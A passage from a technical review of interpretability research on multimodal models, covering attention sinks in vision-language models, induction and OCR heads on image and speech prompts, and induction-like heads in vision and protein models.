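| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3 | 66% | 73%, 73% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3 | 73% | 73%, 73% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3 | 12% | 68%, 61% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3 | 24% | 71%, 68% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | Qwen3 | 8% | 64%, 61% |
| InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5 | 2% | 70%, 71% |
| Pixtral-12B | Mistral | 76% | 50%, 50% |
| Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4 | 63% | 68%, 65% |
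| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4 | 66% | 44%, 44% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Gemma-4 | 81% | 39%, 36% |

With a cutoff of 15 per cent, seven models have image sinks and three do not. Qwen3-VL-2B is borderline because its share rose to 17 and 20 per cent on two sets of higher-resolution images.

The most informative comparison is between InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, which share a vision encoder but use different language models. Sinks receive 2 per cent of the attention to the image in InternVL3 and 24 per cent in InternVL3.5. The gap also appeared on the higher-resolution sets, where the shares were 7 and 41 per cent on one set and 4 and 28 per cent on the other. If the encoder alone determined whether these sinks appeared, the two models should have had much more similar shares. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because InternVL3.5 ran with its own reasoning prompt and the prompt affects the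 measurements.

Sink strength depends on more than the language model. Sinks hold 66 per cent of the attention in Qwen3-VL-8B but 24 per cent in InternVL3.5-8B, although both use Qwen3. Model size also matters, since the 2B models in both families have much weaker sinks than the 8B models.

### A shared key direction

The ten-model study also tested six ways of recognizing an image sink from its vectors in the language model. The one that worked everywhere compares the token's key with the key of the text sink, usually the first token of the prompt:

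c_j = cos(k_j − k̄, k_t − k̄)

k_j is the key of image token j, k_t is the key of the text sink, and k̄ is the average key of the image tokens. Subtracting k̄ removes whatever the image keys have in common. The researchers scored each detector by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sink scores higher than a randomly chosen non-sink. The key-based detector had an AUC of at least 99 per cent in all seven models with sinks. The overall norm of a token's vector, a rougher measure than Kang and colleagues' ratio, had an AUC of only 25 per cent in one Gemma-4 model.

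In the four models that have sinks and use full attention in every layer (the two larger Qwen3-VL models, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B), the median cosine between the image sinks and the text sink was 0.95 or higher. A head's query that matches the text sink will therefore match the image sinks too. When the researchers gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, these tokens took 91 to 97 per cent of the attention to the image. This was nearly guaranteed, because tokens with the same key get about the same score. It is more surprising that image tokens acquire this key at all.

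### Where the attention goes when the sinks are removed

To produce the accuracy figures in the table, the researchers found the image tokens whose keys point towards the text sink's key. They set each key's component in that direction to the image's median and left the queries and values unchanged. In the four full-attention models with sinks, the text sink's share of the question's attention rose by 10 to 21 percentage points. Attention to the relevant object did not increase, but the object contained the most-attended image token on 16 to 72 per cent of images, up from none, because the image sinks no longer received more attention than it did.

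The paper describes the image sinks' attention as borrowed from the text sink, but the softmax alone could produce much of this result. Suppose a head gives 50 per cent of its attention to the text sink, 20 to an image sink and 30 to everything else. Removing the image sink raises the other two shares to 62.5 and 37.5 per cent, so most of the freed attention goes to the text sink because it already had the most.

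The value vectors are better evidence that the two kinds of sink serve the same function. In the full-attention models, an image sink's value vector is less than a tenth as long as the median for image tokens, and it points in much the same direction as the text sink's. At the peak layer, image sinks receive 29 to 77 per cent of the attention to the image but contribute only 3 to 16 per cent of the output's size. Like a text sink, an image sink therefore lets a head add almost nothing to its output. This also explains why accuracy fell by at most three points in these four models.

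The seven-point loss in Qwen3-VL-2B seems to be a side effect of the edit. At layer 2, moving some weakly aligned keys to the median created a new sink that received nearly 1,000 times an even share of attention. When the researchers edited only the upper three quarters of the layers, accuracy recovered to 65 per cent, compared with 66 per cent in a second run of the unedited model.

In Gemma-4, most layers use a sliding window, so each token can attend only to a limited number of preceding tokens. In these layers, the question can't attend to the text before the image, and a few image tokens absorb the attention instead. Their value vectors have ordinary lengths and dominate the layers' output, so these tokens affect the model. The paper suggests that they replace the unreachable text sink. When the researchers shrank the image until the whole prompt fitted in the window, the image's share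 of the question's attention fell from 51–60 per cent to 14–19 per cent. The attention moved to the earlier text as a whole, with little going to the text sink. The image tokens therefore seem to replace all the earlier text rather than just the sink, although the smaller image also contained less detail, which may have contributed to the drop.

### Is the attention on sinks wasted?

Kang and colleagues argue that a model could use the attention on sinks to process the image in more detail. Their method moves 60 per cent of that attention to other image tokens, but only in heads that already attend mainly to image content. This raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on an object hallucination test from 84.8 to 85.9 per cent. When they applied the method to every head, the model scored zero on all three benchmarks they tried.

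The ten-model study tried a similar redistribution in Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, and accuracy stayed flat even when the redistribution covered every head. The outcomes probably differ because Kang and colleagues also removed attention from the text sinks, while the later study moved only the attention on image sinks. A head that relies on the text sink to stay inactive would, without it, write unwanted image content into every token. This would mean that the model needs the text sink but can work without the image sinks.

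### Tokens that were already sinks in the encoder

All of the detectors described so far use the language model's vectors. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *To Sink or Not to Sink*, instead followed the encoder's artifact tokens into the language model. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they selected image tokens with a norm of at least 100 in the encoder, typically three to five per image. In the language model, these tokens had high values in dimensions 982, 2494 and 3263, not in 1415 and 2533. Kang and colleagues' score would therefore treat these tokens as ordinary, and the redistribution step would give them extra attention.

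While the language model generated its answers, a sink formed in the encoder received an average of 1.13 per cent of the attention, one formed in the language model received 1.27 per cent, and any other image token received 0.15 per cent. Luo and colleagues conclude that the encoder's sinks matter to the language model.

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) report in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* that the language model "largely disregards" encoder sinks. They also studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, so a difference in models can't explain the disagreement. They used a lower threshold for sinks, a norm above 75 in the encoder's last layer, but this probably makes little difference because Luo and colleagues found that most tokens have norms below 60 and only a few exceed 100.

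The two papers may be describing different quantities. LLaVA-1.5-7B represents an image with 576 tokens, so the averages from Luo and colleagues make sense only as shares of the attention within the image. An even share would be 0.17 per cent per token. Encoder sinks average 1.13 per cent each, about 6.5 times as much, but three to five of them hold only 3 to 6 per cent in total. The average per sink is also far below the 100-fold threshold in the ten-model study, though an average can hide much higher peaks at particular layers.

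Two studies of the same model could also reach different conclusions because they measured different layers. Song and Yoo (2026) found in *SAGE* that attention in the early and late layers of VLMs collapses onto the same image regions whatever the prompt, while attention in the middle layers follows the question. The main text of Fan and colleagues' paper gives no attention figure for encoder sinks, so we cannot tell whether this explains the conflict. If they mean that each encoder sink receives much less attention than a sink formed in the language model, the figures of 1.13 and 1.27 per cent contradict them.

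The papers also disagree about what encoder sinks contain. Fan and colleagues averaged each image's encoder sinks and found that the averages were almost identical across 1,000 images, with cosine similarities above 0.99. They conclude that these tokens are redundant placeholders. Luo and colleagues passed image tokens through the language model while preventing other tokens from attending to them, and recorded which words the image tokens produced. Encoder sinks from 300 pictures of cats were strongly associated with "cat", and those from 300 pictures of people with "person". Other image tokens had much weaker associations with these words.

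Both results can be correct. The vectors (100, 10, 0) and (100, 0, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, but their second and third numbers distinguish them. An encoder sink could similarly have a large component that is the same in every image and a small one that identifies the main object. A similarity score would mostly reflect the large component, but a later layer could still use the small one.

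The accuracy tests are also compatible. When Fan and colleagues removed the encoder sinks from the input, the average score over four groups of tasks was 52.8, compared with 52.7 for the intact model, so the model can manage without these tokens. Luo and colleagues found that the model did well on questions about simple images as a whole when given only the encoder sinks, so the sinks carry useful information. On questions about details in complex images, it did better without them. The sinks can be useful but not necessary if the other image tokens carry the same information.

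### Two populations of sinks in one model

Evidence from LLaVA-1.5-7B supports two populations of image sinks. Sinks from the vision encoder already have large norms when they reach the language model, and they activate dimensions that become prominent only after multimodal training. The others develop massive activations inside the language model, in the dimensions it uses for text. Fan and colleagues found that the second MLP block rotates these tokens' vectors to nearly the same direction as the start-of-text token's vector.

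The origins are partly connected, because the tokens that become sinks in the language model are already unusual when they enter it. Before the language model's first layer, their cosine similarity across images is above 0.95. The encoder and projector therefore seem to produce a recognizable kind of token, which the language model's early layers turn into a sink. That would fit the ten-model comparison, in which the language model strongly affected whether sinks appeared, but sink strength still varied among models with the same language-model family.

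Image-token sinks that form in the language model closely resemble text sinks. They share key directions and dimensions with massive activations, and in full-attention models they contribute just as little to the attention output. But the same weights process both kinds of token, so this resemblance can't show that separately trained vision and language models develop the same mechanism. Encoder sinks do come from a separately trained vision model, and in LLaVA they remain distinguishable from the sinks that form in the language model. The term "visual attention sinks" covers both, even though their causes differ.

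It is still unclear why the language model's heads attend to encoder sinks. Comparing the encoder sinks' keys with the text sink's key in LLaVA would help. If the keys align, the heads use encoder sinks as they use the text sink, to absorb attention they don't need elsewhere, despite the sinks' different dimensions. Otherwise, the heads must attend to encoder sinks for some other reason, perhaps for the information about the whole image.

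## Do induction heads operate when the examples are images or speech?

Suppose a prompt gives a vision-language model (VLM) a picture of a teapot labelled "dax", a picture of a lizard labelled "blick", and then a new picture of a lizard. An induction head could produce "blick" by matching the new picture to the earlier lizard and copying the label that followed it. But the standard induction circuit matches a token to an identical earlier token, and two pictures of lizards are unlikely to share any identical patches.

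A VLM's language model has induction heads from its text training before it receives any images, just as it has a text sink. Finding that these heads operate on image prompts therefore doesn't show that image training produced them.

### Matching by sound and meaning in text

Induction in text doesn't always require exact copies either. In one poem, the rhyme-matching head that Luger and colleagues found in Claude Haiku 3.5 attends from "gleam", which has not occurred before, to the line break after "dream". The main pair of features behind the attention score was an "ea" sound at the end of a line in the query and a line break after an "ee" sound in the key. In literal induction, the pair would be "the current token is X" in the query and "this token comes after X" in the key.

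As in literal induction, the OV circuit read a line break and raised the probability of a line break, so only the QK circuit was matching loosely. Luger and colleagues also found heads that match words across languages, antonyms, and words for relatives, such as "aunt" and "uncle". Heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely. The usual induction score misses the loose matches because it counts only repeated tokens.

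*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* provides causal evidence that loose and literal copying use different heads. The experiments gave the model a list of ten words, then a second list to complete. In Llama-2-7B, removing the heads that copy whole concepts lowered accuracy when the second list contained translations, synonyms or antonyms, but not when it repeated nonsense tokens. Removing the heads that copy single tokens had the opposite effect. With 32 of these token-copying heads removed, the model paraphrased a passage it would otherwise have copied word for word.

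The concept heads also carry a word's meaning separately from its language. The researchers took the outputs of 80 concept heads while the model translated "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to produce the Chinese word for "child". In principle, such a head could also carry the meaning of a picture, if the image tokens encoded it in a form the head could read.

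A match can also depend on more than one token. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, repeated a phrase from *Richard III* seven times and examined induction heads in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. One head attended mostly to the latest repetition, one to the first, and one about equally to all of them. When they scrambled the words of the third repetition, two heads almost stopped attending to it, although it contained the same tokens. How much these two heads attend to an earlier occurrence therefore depends on the surrounding context. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can perform soft matching, so this kind of loose matching requires no additional components.

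An image version of induction might therefore need only a change in the QK circuit. The labels in the lizard example are text, so the OV circuit could copy "blick" as it would from any other prompt. The difficult part is matching one lizard image with another, which the QK circuit would have to do.

### Heads that copy words out of images

Some heads in VLMs can also copy from the image tokens themselves. Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, printed random English words on photographs and asked four VLMs to transcribe them. They decoded each head's output on its own and scored the head by the probability of the printed word. When they replaced the outputs of the top-scoring 10 per cent of heads with their averages, the models could no longer do the task. Most of these heads were in late layers, but removing the same number of random late-layer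 heads reduced performance less.

The same heads work on parts of an image that contain no writing. Forcing them to attend to a bird's wing made Qwen3-VL-8B output "feathers", and forcing them to attend to a branch made it output "branch". This closely resembles what a copying head does in text. Researchers can test for it because a VLM, unlike an image classifier, has an output vocabulary of words.

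These are copying heads and not necessarily induction heads. Where they attend depends on the prompt. In one image, they attended to a subtitle given a request for a transcription and to a mouse given a question about the animal. Feucht and colleagues did not test whether the heads can find a token by matching the query to an earlier example, which is the other half of induction.

### A two-layer model with two modalities

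For the matching half, Huang, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers whose whole circuit was small enough to trace. Most of their experiments replaced real images and text with random vectors, each close to the centre of its class. The vectors had 64 numbers in the first modality and 32 in the second. Each prompt contained eight triplets (a first-modality item, a second-modality item and their shared label), followed by an unlabelled pair. The test classes were new to the model or had reshuffled labels, so memorized answers didn't help.

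Huang and colleagues trained the model on the first modality alone, which stands in for text. They then added the second modality through a small projector, much as developers connect a vision encoder to a language model.

They tracked the circuit with two scores. Previous-token strength is the average attention from each token to the one before it, as in Trott's score for text models. The other score is new:

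induction strength = (1 / |S|) Σ A(q, j), for j in S

Here q is the final query token, and S is the set of positions right after context examples of the query's class, which hold the correct labels. Induction strength is an average over these labels rather than a sum, so it can reach 1 if the query's class occurs once in the prompt but can't exceed 0.25 if the class occurs four times. Scores from prompts with different amounts of repetition are therefore not on the same scale.

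In the first stage of training, previous-token strength in layer 1 correlated most closely with in-context accuracy (0.72), ahead of induction strength in layer 2 (0.61). In the second stage, induction strength correlated more closely (0.70) than previous-token strength (0.58). Huang and colleagues conclude that the model builds the circuit on the first modality and then reuses it, mainly improving the match for the second. With rotary position encoding, both attention patterns were more diffuse than with absolute position vectors, and the model needed more varied training data to learn from context.

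### Removing heads and removing modalities

Ablation had much larger effects. The model was right 97 per cent of the time with all its heads, 20 per cent without the previous-token head, and 6 per cent without the induction head. The second modality has 16 labels, so random guessing would also be right about 6 per cent of the time.

A more useful baseline is the accuracy of copying a label from the context at random. With the default settings, each prompt contains two classes, four times each, so a model that could copy labels but not tell the classes apart would be right about half the time. Both ablated models did far worse, so they were no longer reliably copying labels from the context.

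This is strong evidence that the small model needs attention in both layers, but it may not isolate the role of the induction head. The scores refer to one attention matrix per layer. If the tested model has only one head in each layer, removing the induction head removes all the attention in layer 2 and leaves no other head to remove as a control.

Huang and colleagues also replaced one modality with zeros in an intact model. Accuracy was 33.6 per cent without the second modality and 6.3 per cent without the first. They take this as evidence that the model combines both modalities and that the first provides the structure the circuit depends on.

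The larger drop came from setting the first modality to zero, but the circuit they describe should depend mainly on the second. In each triplet, the label comes directly after the second-modality item, so a previous-token head at the label picks up that item and not the first-modality one. The final query token is also a second-modality item, so a circuit that looks back exactly one place would match second-modality items with each other. Zeroing the first modality should then do little harm, while zeroing the second should ruin the match.

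One possible explanation is that some attention goes two places back, from the label to the first-modality item. The main text describes the correlation between this two-back attention and accuracy as negligible, but the appendix reports it as 0.48, not far below the 0.58 for one-back attention. Alternatively, the zeros may disrupt the model in some other way, since it never saw such inputs in training. Replacing each item with one from a random class would be a gentler test, because every input would still look normal.

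Real images gave similar trends but lower accuracy. With Mini-ImageNet photographs as the second modality and 16 training classes, Huang and colleagues report in-context accuracy of about 58 per cent. They call this non-trivial, but if these prompts also contained two classes each, it is only slightly better than copying one of the context's labels at random.

### Induction heads in Qwen2.5-VL

Huang and colleagues tested whether the account holds in a full-sized VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which has 36 layers of 16 heads. They used Open-MI, a benchmark task in which labelled example images precede a query image, with two possible labels. They ranked the VLM's heads on these prompts, and the heads of its text backbone, Qwen2.5-3B, on versions that replaced each example image with a description.

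The head rankings in the VLM and its backbone agree well. The main text reports that 7 of the VLM's top 10 heads of each kind are in the backbone's top 20, though the appendix repeats the figure only for previous-token heads. With 576 heads, unrelated rankings would have an expected overlap of about 0.35 heads.

However, the scores don't measure quite the same thing here as in the small model. Induction strength in Qwen is the average attention from the last token of the prompt to the tokens of the answer. A head could score well by attending to labels in general, or to labels that another part of the network has already marked as correct, so a high score doesn't establish that the head itself matches one image with another.

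The previous-token heads also have less direct access to the images. In the small model, each image is a single vector right before its label. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, counted an average of about 270 tokens per image in Qwen2.5-VL models, and a chat prompt usually has some text between an image and its label. A head that attends one token back from the label would read that text, or at most the last patch of the image. One or more other heads must gather the image's content and move it to a position where the induction head can use it.

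The knockouts removed the five highest-ranked heads of each kind and tested the model on 50 new queries.

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | |
| Top 5 previous-token heads | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| Top 5 induction heads | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Both sets | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Chance | 0.50 | |

With 50 queries, an accuracy of 0.74 has a standard error of √(0.74 × 0.26 / 50), or about 0.06. The difference between two such accuracies has a standard error of about 0.09 if the two sets of answers are independent. The drop for previous-token heads is about one standard error, which is weak evidence of any effect. The drops for induction heads and for both sets of heads are 1.7 and 1.9 standard errors, which is suggestive but below the usual threshold of about 2.

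The comparison could be stronger than this, because all four versions of the model answered the same queries. A drop of 0.16 over 50 queries is a net loss of eight correct answers. If removing the induction heads turned eight right answers wrong and corrected none, chance would rarely produce the result (p = 0.008). If it turned twelve wrong and corrected four, the evidence would be much weaker (p = 0.08). The published accuracies are consistent with either case. An accuracy of 0.65 also can't come from a single count over 50 queries, because it would mean 32.5 correct answers.

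The starting accuracy is uncertain too. In a separate comparison of model sizes, Huang and colleagues report that the intact Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 58.75 per cent on Open-MI. That is about what it scored here without its induction heads, although the two tests may have used different numbers of examples.

Huang and colleagues do not report knocking out random heads as a control, so their Qwen result is consistent with a causal role for induction heads in multimodal in-context learning but does not establish one. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) includes this control for text models. Removing the induction heads reduced two smaller models to chance on a synthetic prediction task and severely impaired a model with 3 billion parameters, while removing the same number of random heads of other kinds did little or no harm.

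In a final experiment, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the VLM on 100 Open-MI examples. Induction strength rose along with accuracy, while previous-token strength stayed flat. They conclude that multimodal training refines the inherited circuit rather than rebuilding it. But they tracked only the heads that already ranked highest, so they would have missed any new induction head that formed elsewhere. They describe the link from the small models to full-sized ones as a qualitative bridge that they haven't fully verified.

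### Do VLMs use the example images?

An induction head can be active in a multimodal prompt without using any of the images. Suppose the prompt shows several photographs with captions that all begin "A dog on a". When the model starts a new caption with "A dog", an ordinary text induction head can match those words to the earlier captions and continue with "on a".

This is a serious concern because VLMs often rely on the text of their examples. Huang and colleagues cite Baldassini and colleagues (2024) and Chen and colleagues (2025) as finding that text often largely drives apparent multimodal in-context learning. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (2025) also concludes that the models it evaluates learn mainly from the text in the context and do not "see" the images.

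This objection applies less to Open-MI than to captioning, because Open-MI's labels are separate from the objects' real names and the text of a prompt shouldn't reveal which of the two labels belongs to the query image. The intact model's accuracy of 0.74 on 50 queries is more than three standard errors above chance, so the model probably used the images. But the images could affect the answer through other heads, while the heads that Huang and colleagues removed only read out the chosen label.

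A direct test would swap the two example images and keep the text the same. If a head finds labels by matching images, its attention should move from one label to the other, but if it relies on the text, its attention should stay on the same label. Blocking only the head's attention to the labels would then show whether that attention affects the model's answer.

In text models, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* found that removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did. The same may be true of VLMs, so even convincing evidence that induction heads operate on images or speech would not show that they are the main source of multimodal in-context learning.

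### Speech tokens in SpiritLM

Speech allows a more direct test than images because some speech models turn sound into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A speech token can recur exactly, so researchers can apply the prefix-matching score almost unchanged. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) applies the score to SpiritLM, a version of Llama-2-7B further trained on mixed sequences of text and speech.

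SpiritLM's task was to read a sentence aloud. Each prompt gave one or more example sentences in both text and speech, then a new sentence in text only, and the model had to produce the speech. A separate speech-recognition model transcribed the output so the researchers could count errors. SpiritLM did clearly better with one example than with none, and better still with two, but more examples didn't help further. In the basic version of the task, the examples shared no words with the new sentence.

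To find induction heads, Pouw and colleagues computed prefix-matching scores on the prompts themselves, separately for speech and text tokens, and took the top 50 heads for each. The two sets shared 25 heads, whereas two random sets of 50 from SpiritLM's 1,024 heads would share about 2.4 on average. Some heads therefore match prefixes in both speech and text, while others rank highly in only one.

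Sounds often recur within a short stretch of speech, so a head that only attends to nearby tokens might get a high score on these prompts. Pouw and colleagues also used sequences of 50 different random tokens, repeated four times, which largely removes this problem. The scores were distributed similarly across the heads for speech tokens, text tokens and a mixture of both.

They then set the outputs of different groups of heads to zero:

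- Removing the top 50 heads for speech, or the top 50 for text, caused a large drop in performance.
- Removing only the 25 heads unique to the speech set did about as much damage as removing the full set.
- Removing the 25 heads unique to the text set did less.
- Removing 50 random heads from outside these groups had only a small effect.
- Removing the 50 heads that attended most to irrelevant earlier tokens slightly improved performance.

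These controls make the evidence much stronger than it is for Qwen. Removing 25 of the speech-only heads did far more harm than removing 50 random heads. This suggests that prefix matching on speech matters more for this task than prefix matching on text.

The heads' contribution is less clear. In the basic task, the examples and the new sentence share no words, so copying a stretch of example speech can't produce the right words. The heads might copy shorter runs of sound that occur in many words, or they might help SpiritLM produce any intelligible speech, with or without examples. Pouw and colleagues conclude that the ablation removes the model's ability to learn from context. Removing the same heads when the prompt contains no example would show how much of the damage is to speech production in general.

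Pouw and colleagues found that doubling the speed of the example speech made performance substantially worse, while changing its pitch range or loudness had little effect. Slow speech contains relatively more repeated tokens than fast speech, and the top speech heads gave relatively more attention to prefix matches when the speech was slow. The researchers suggest that some examples work better because they offer more opportunities for prefix matching, but they leave this hypothesis for future work.

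### Inherited heads and heads that form in another modality

An inherited head already performed the same function in the text model before multimodal training began. Qwen2.5-VL's language model starts from Qwen2.5's weights, so each of its heads is the same head as in Qwen2.5, with more training. Researchers can therefore check whether a head is inherited by comparing head numbers between the two models, which isn't useful for models trained separately.

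The table lists the published overlaps. The first two rows compare a model with its text backbone, and the last two compare modalities within one model. The chance figures assume that every head is equally likely to rank highly. But heads of one type tend to cluster in certain layers, so the true chance levels are probably somewhat higher.

| Comparison | Type of head | Overlap | By chance | Source |
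|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B and its backbone | Previous-token | 7 of the top 10 in the backbone's top 20 | 0.35 | Huang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-8B and its backbone | Text retrieval | 46 of the top 58 | 2.9 | Li and colleagues |
| Text and image tasks in six VLMs | Retrieval | 51% on average | 5% | Li and colleagues |
| Text and speech tokens in SpiritLM | Prefix-matching | 25 of the top 50 | 2.4 | Pouw and colleagues |

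The best-controlled evidence of inheritance comes from retrieval heads, which are not induction heads. Li and colleagues hid one relevant passage or image in a long document and measured how much attention each head gave it from a question's tokens. They subtracted the attention it received when the question was "N/A", so that a head wouldn't score highly for attending to the same place whatever the question. Masking the selected heads cut Qwen3-VL-8B's score on one long-document test from 48.2 to 5.7 per cent, while masking random heads cut it to 32.2 per cent. Masking random heads from the same layers as the retrieval heads also did less damage in the hidden-evidence task.

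The 46 inherited heads retrieve text, so they don't show that image-retrieval heads are inherited too. But when Li and colleagues presented the relevant sentence as a picture of its words, 79 per cent of the heads involved were the same as for ordinary text, compared with 51 per cent for other images. The model seems to use its text heads for images that contain language. This fits the OCR experiments, in which heads that read printed words could also identify a wing or a branch.

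The origin of SpiritLM's 25 speech-only heads is unknown. They might have been weaker induction heads in Llama-2-7B that became specialized, or might have done something else before the speech training. Checking their prefix-matching scores on text in the original Llama would help distinguish these possibilities. Pouw and colleagues found that Llama's scores on random text were generally higher than SpiritLM's. Further training may therefore have weakened the inherited induction heads, even as some heads came to be used for speech.

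Showing that induction heads can form in another modality requires a model without a text-trained backbone. In the closest experiment so far, Huang and colleagues trained their small model on both synthetic modalities from the start. With 2,048 or 4,096 classes in the second modality, in-context accuracy stayed between 56 and 59 per cent, however many classes the first modality had. With 8,192 or more, it was usually between 87 and 96 per cent. Accuracy therefore depended mainly on variety in the second modality, the reverse of what happened when the model learned the first modality beforehand.

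Huang and colleagues in effect attribute this reversal to word order. The label comes right after the second-modality item, so the easiest circuit to learn is one that looks back one place and matches items of that modality. If they are right, text leads in VLMs because the language model learns it first, not because induction suits text better than images. The experiment supports this only for single vectors with a label attached. An induction head has much less to match or copy when a photograph is spread over hundreds of patches with no label after it.

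## Do models trained only on images have heads that copy or carry a task?

Induction in text relies on tokens repeating exactly and having a single next token, but image patches do neither. A vision transformer (ViT) that classifies photographs also never predicts a patch. In *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, Joseph lists whether vision models have induction heads as an open problem, because the definition from language does not work when attention is bidirectional.

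In a model trained only on images, a head might use the surroundings of a missing patch to find a matching region and copy from it. A head might also carry a compact representation of a task shown in an example image, as function-vector heads do in language models.

### A test with a repeated block

Models trained to fill in hidden patches are the best place to look for copying, because they have something to predict. One possible test fills a 14 by 14 grid with patches cut at random from different photographs, so that neighbouring patches don't predict each other. The researcher copies a 4 by 4 block to another part of the grid and hides one of the four central patches in the copy. An induction head should attend from the hidden patch, m, to the patch in the same place in the original block, m′. The score for head h averages this attention over many images:

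score(h) = mean of A_h(m, m′)

Evenly spread attention would again score about 0.005.

This version leaves out the step from the match to the next token. A causal language model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, so the head must attend to the token after the match. Here the model can use the patches on every side of the gap, and it needs the patch at the same position in the other block.

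The test has to rule out heads that simply attend to similar patches. Some ViT heads group patches by hue or brightness, and with nothing hidden, such a head would attend strongly from each patch to its copy without using the context. Hiding the patch removes its content from the query, but earlier layers may blend the neighbours into its vector, and a head could then attend to any place with a similar mix of colours. A third block, used as a decoy, would reveal this if it had the same eight neighbours rearranged around a different central patch. A head that matches the arrangement should attend more to the original block, while one that matches the mix should divide its attention between the two. The blocks also have to move from image to image, or a head that attends at one fixed displacement could get a perfect score.

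To test for copying, a researcher would check whether the head's output makes the model more likely to fill a missing patch with the patch the head attends to. Some image models choose each missing patch from a fixed codebook of visual tokens, which can stand in for a vocabulary. A classifier has only its list of classes, but its class scores might serve as a rough vocabulary. When Joseph applied a ViT's ImageNet classifier to every patch of a photograph, patches on the cat were labelled "cat". However, a yellow patch on a goldfinch could represent the colour, the wing or the bird, and ImageNet has no classes for colours.

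High scores for matching and copying would show that a head can use a missing patch's surroundings to find its counterpart and help restore the missing patch. The head might still not do this in ordinary photographs, where exact repeats are rare, or help the model learn a task from an example.

A model with a low score might still be able to copy. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) applies the original text test to models with 1.7 billion parameters. Models with a dedicated copying component had 4 induction heads at a length of 128 tokens, while ordinary models had 13 to 15. The models with the copying component still copied random sequences better.

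No one seems to have published the repeated-block test for images. Lack of software is no longer much of an obstacle, since the toolkit *Prisma* (2025) provides circuit-analysis tools and access to more than 75 vision and video transformers.

### Repeated segments in proteins

The closest precedent comes from models of proteins, which are chains of 20 standard amino acids. Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues studied two models that attend in both directions and learn to fill in hidden amino acids (*Induction Meets Biology*, 2026). They built chains of 200 random amino acids in which one segment, 10 to 30 long, occurred twice, and hid one amino acid in one of the copies. The larger model, ESM-3, restored it correctly 99.8 per cent of the time. In natural proteins where up to half of the segment differed between the copies, it was right 79 per cent of the time.

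Pomerants and colleagues looked for the components responsible by altering the other copy of the segment and estimating how much each head's changed output affected the prediction. For the inexact repeats, 149 of ESM-3's 1,152 heads consistently affected the prediction. Of these, 99 attend at a fixed offset and 43 favour particular amino acids. The remaining seven are induction heads, which attend to the aligned position in the other copy and promote the amino acid there.

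Half of their induction score is the average attention between aligned positions, most of which are visible and hold the same amino acid in both copies. A head that only matched identical amino acids could raise this half, but only modestly. Each amino acid occurs about ten times in a random chain of 200, so such a head would give the aligned position about a tenth of its attention. The other half measures copying at the hidden position, where the query has no amino acid to match.

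The attributions suggest that fixed-offset heads and MLP neurons first build a description of the surroundings, which the induction heads in the middle layers then use. The input had little direct influence on the induction heads. Induction in text also depends on an earlier head, but a hidden patch needs more preparation, because earlier heads must gather information from the neighbours of both the gap and its counterpart. Offset local heads could do this in a ViT, since they preserve direction.

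The protein results show that induction heads can form without text or a causal mask. They make similar heads in image models more plausible because the repeats don't have to be exact, and some early neurons respond to groups of amino acids that often replace one another in evolution. But a protein is a sequence of tokens from a small vocabulary, so its repeats are much easier to align than similar regions of a photograph.

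### Image models that predict the next token

Some image generators represent a picture as codebook tokens and produce them row by row, predicting each token from the earlier ones. The definition of an induction head in text models applies to these generators almost unchanged. A researcher could feed in a random sequence of visual tokens twice and measure how much each repeated token attends to the token that followed its first occurrence. The codebook would also make the copying test possible. There appears to be no published test of this kind on an image or video model, so it is unknown whether these models have induction heads.

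Work on related questions gives a few hints. *Autoregressive Image Generation Needs Only a Few Lines of Cached Tokens* (2025) reports that attention concentrates on tokens near the current one and on the conditioning tokens, which specify what to generate. In shallow layers, the conditioning tokens receive up to 20 times as much attention as the visual tokens on average. *Understand Before You Generate* (2025) reports the same pattern, and also that the tokenizer may assign entirely different tokens to an object when it is transformed. Exact token matches may therefore be rare even when an image shows the same object twice.

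These findings don't rule out induction heads. A few such heads may not show up in an average, and text induction heads also attend to a default token when nothing repeats. Newer generators produce a coarse image and then successively finer ones. Each step yields many tokens, so "the token that came next" again has no clear meaning. *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026) calls the interpretability of these models "largely underexplored".

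### Composition circuits

A short forum post proposes the "composition circuit" as a looser counterpart to induction. First, a head attends to the patches around the current one in several directions, much as a previous-token head attends to the token before. A later "composition head" then gathers the relevant features into the central patch, where an MLP can recognize the combination. For example, several patches might contain green diagonals and curves that together make up a grasshopper's head.

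The author offered this as a hypothesis before running experiments. Heads with the required local pattern exist in early ViT layers, but the author had not looked for composition heads. An update to the post shows attention maps for one image of a truck. In these maps, strong local bands are replaced by more global attention from about layer 8 or 9. This fits the hypothesis, but also almost any account in which a ViT combines local details before it interprets the whole scene.

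It is also unclear why the circuit needs its second head, since a head that attends to the neighbouring patches already writes a mixture of their values into the central patch, and an MLP could process that mixture directly. To support the hypothesis, a researcher would have to find a later head that depends on the local head's output, block only the connection between them, and show that the model then loses the combined feature.

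The proposed composition circuit, even if confirmed, would resemble induction only in that an earlier head feeds a later one. It doesn't search for a previous occurrence or copy what accompanied that occurrence, so "composition" is a better name for it than "visual induction".

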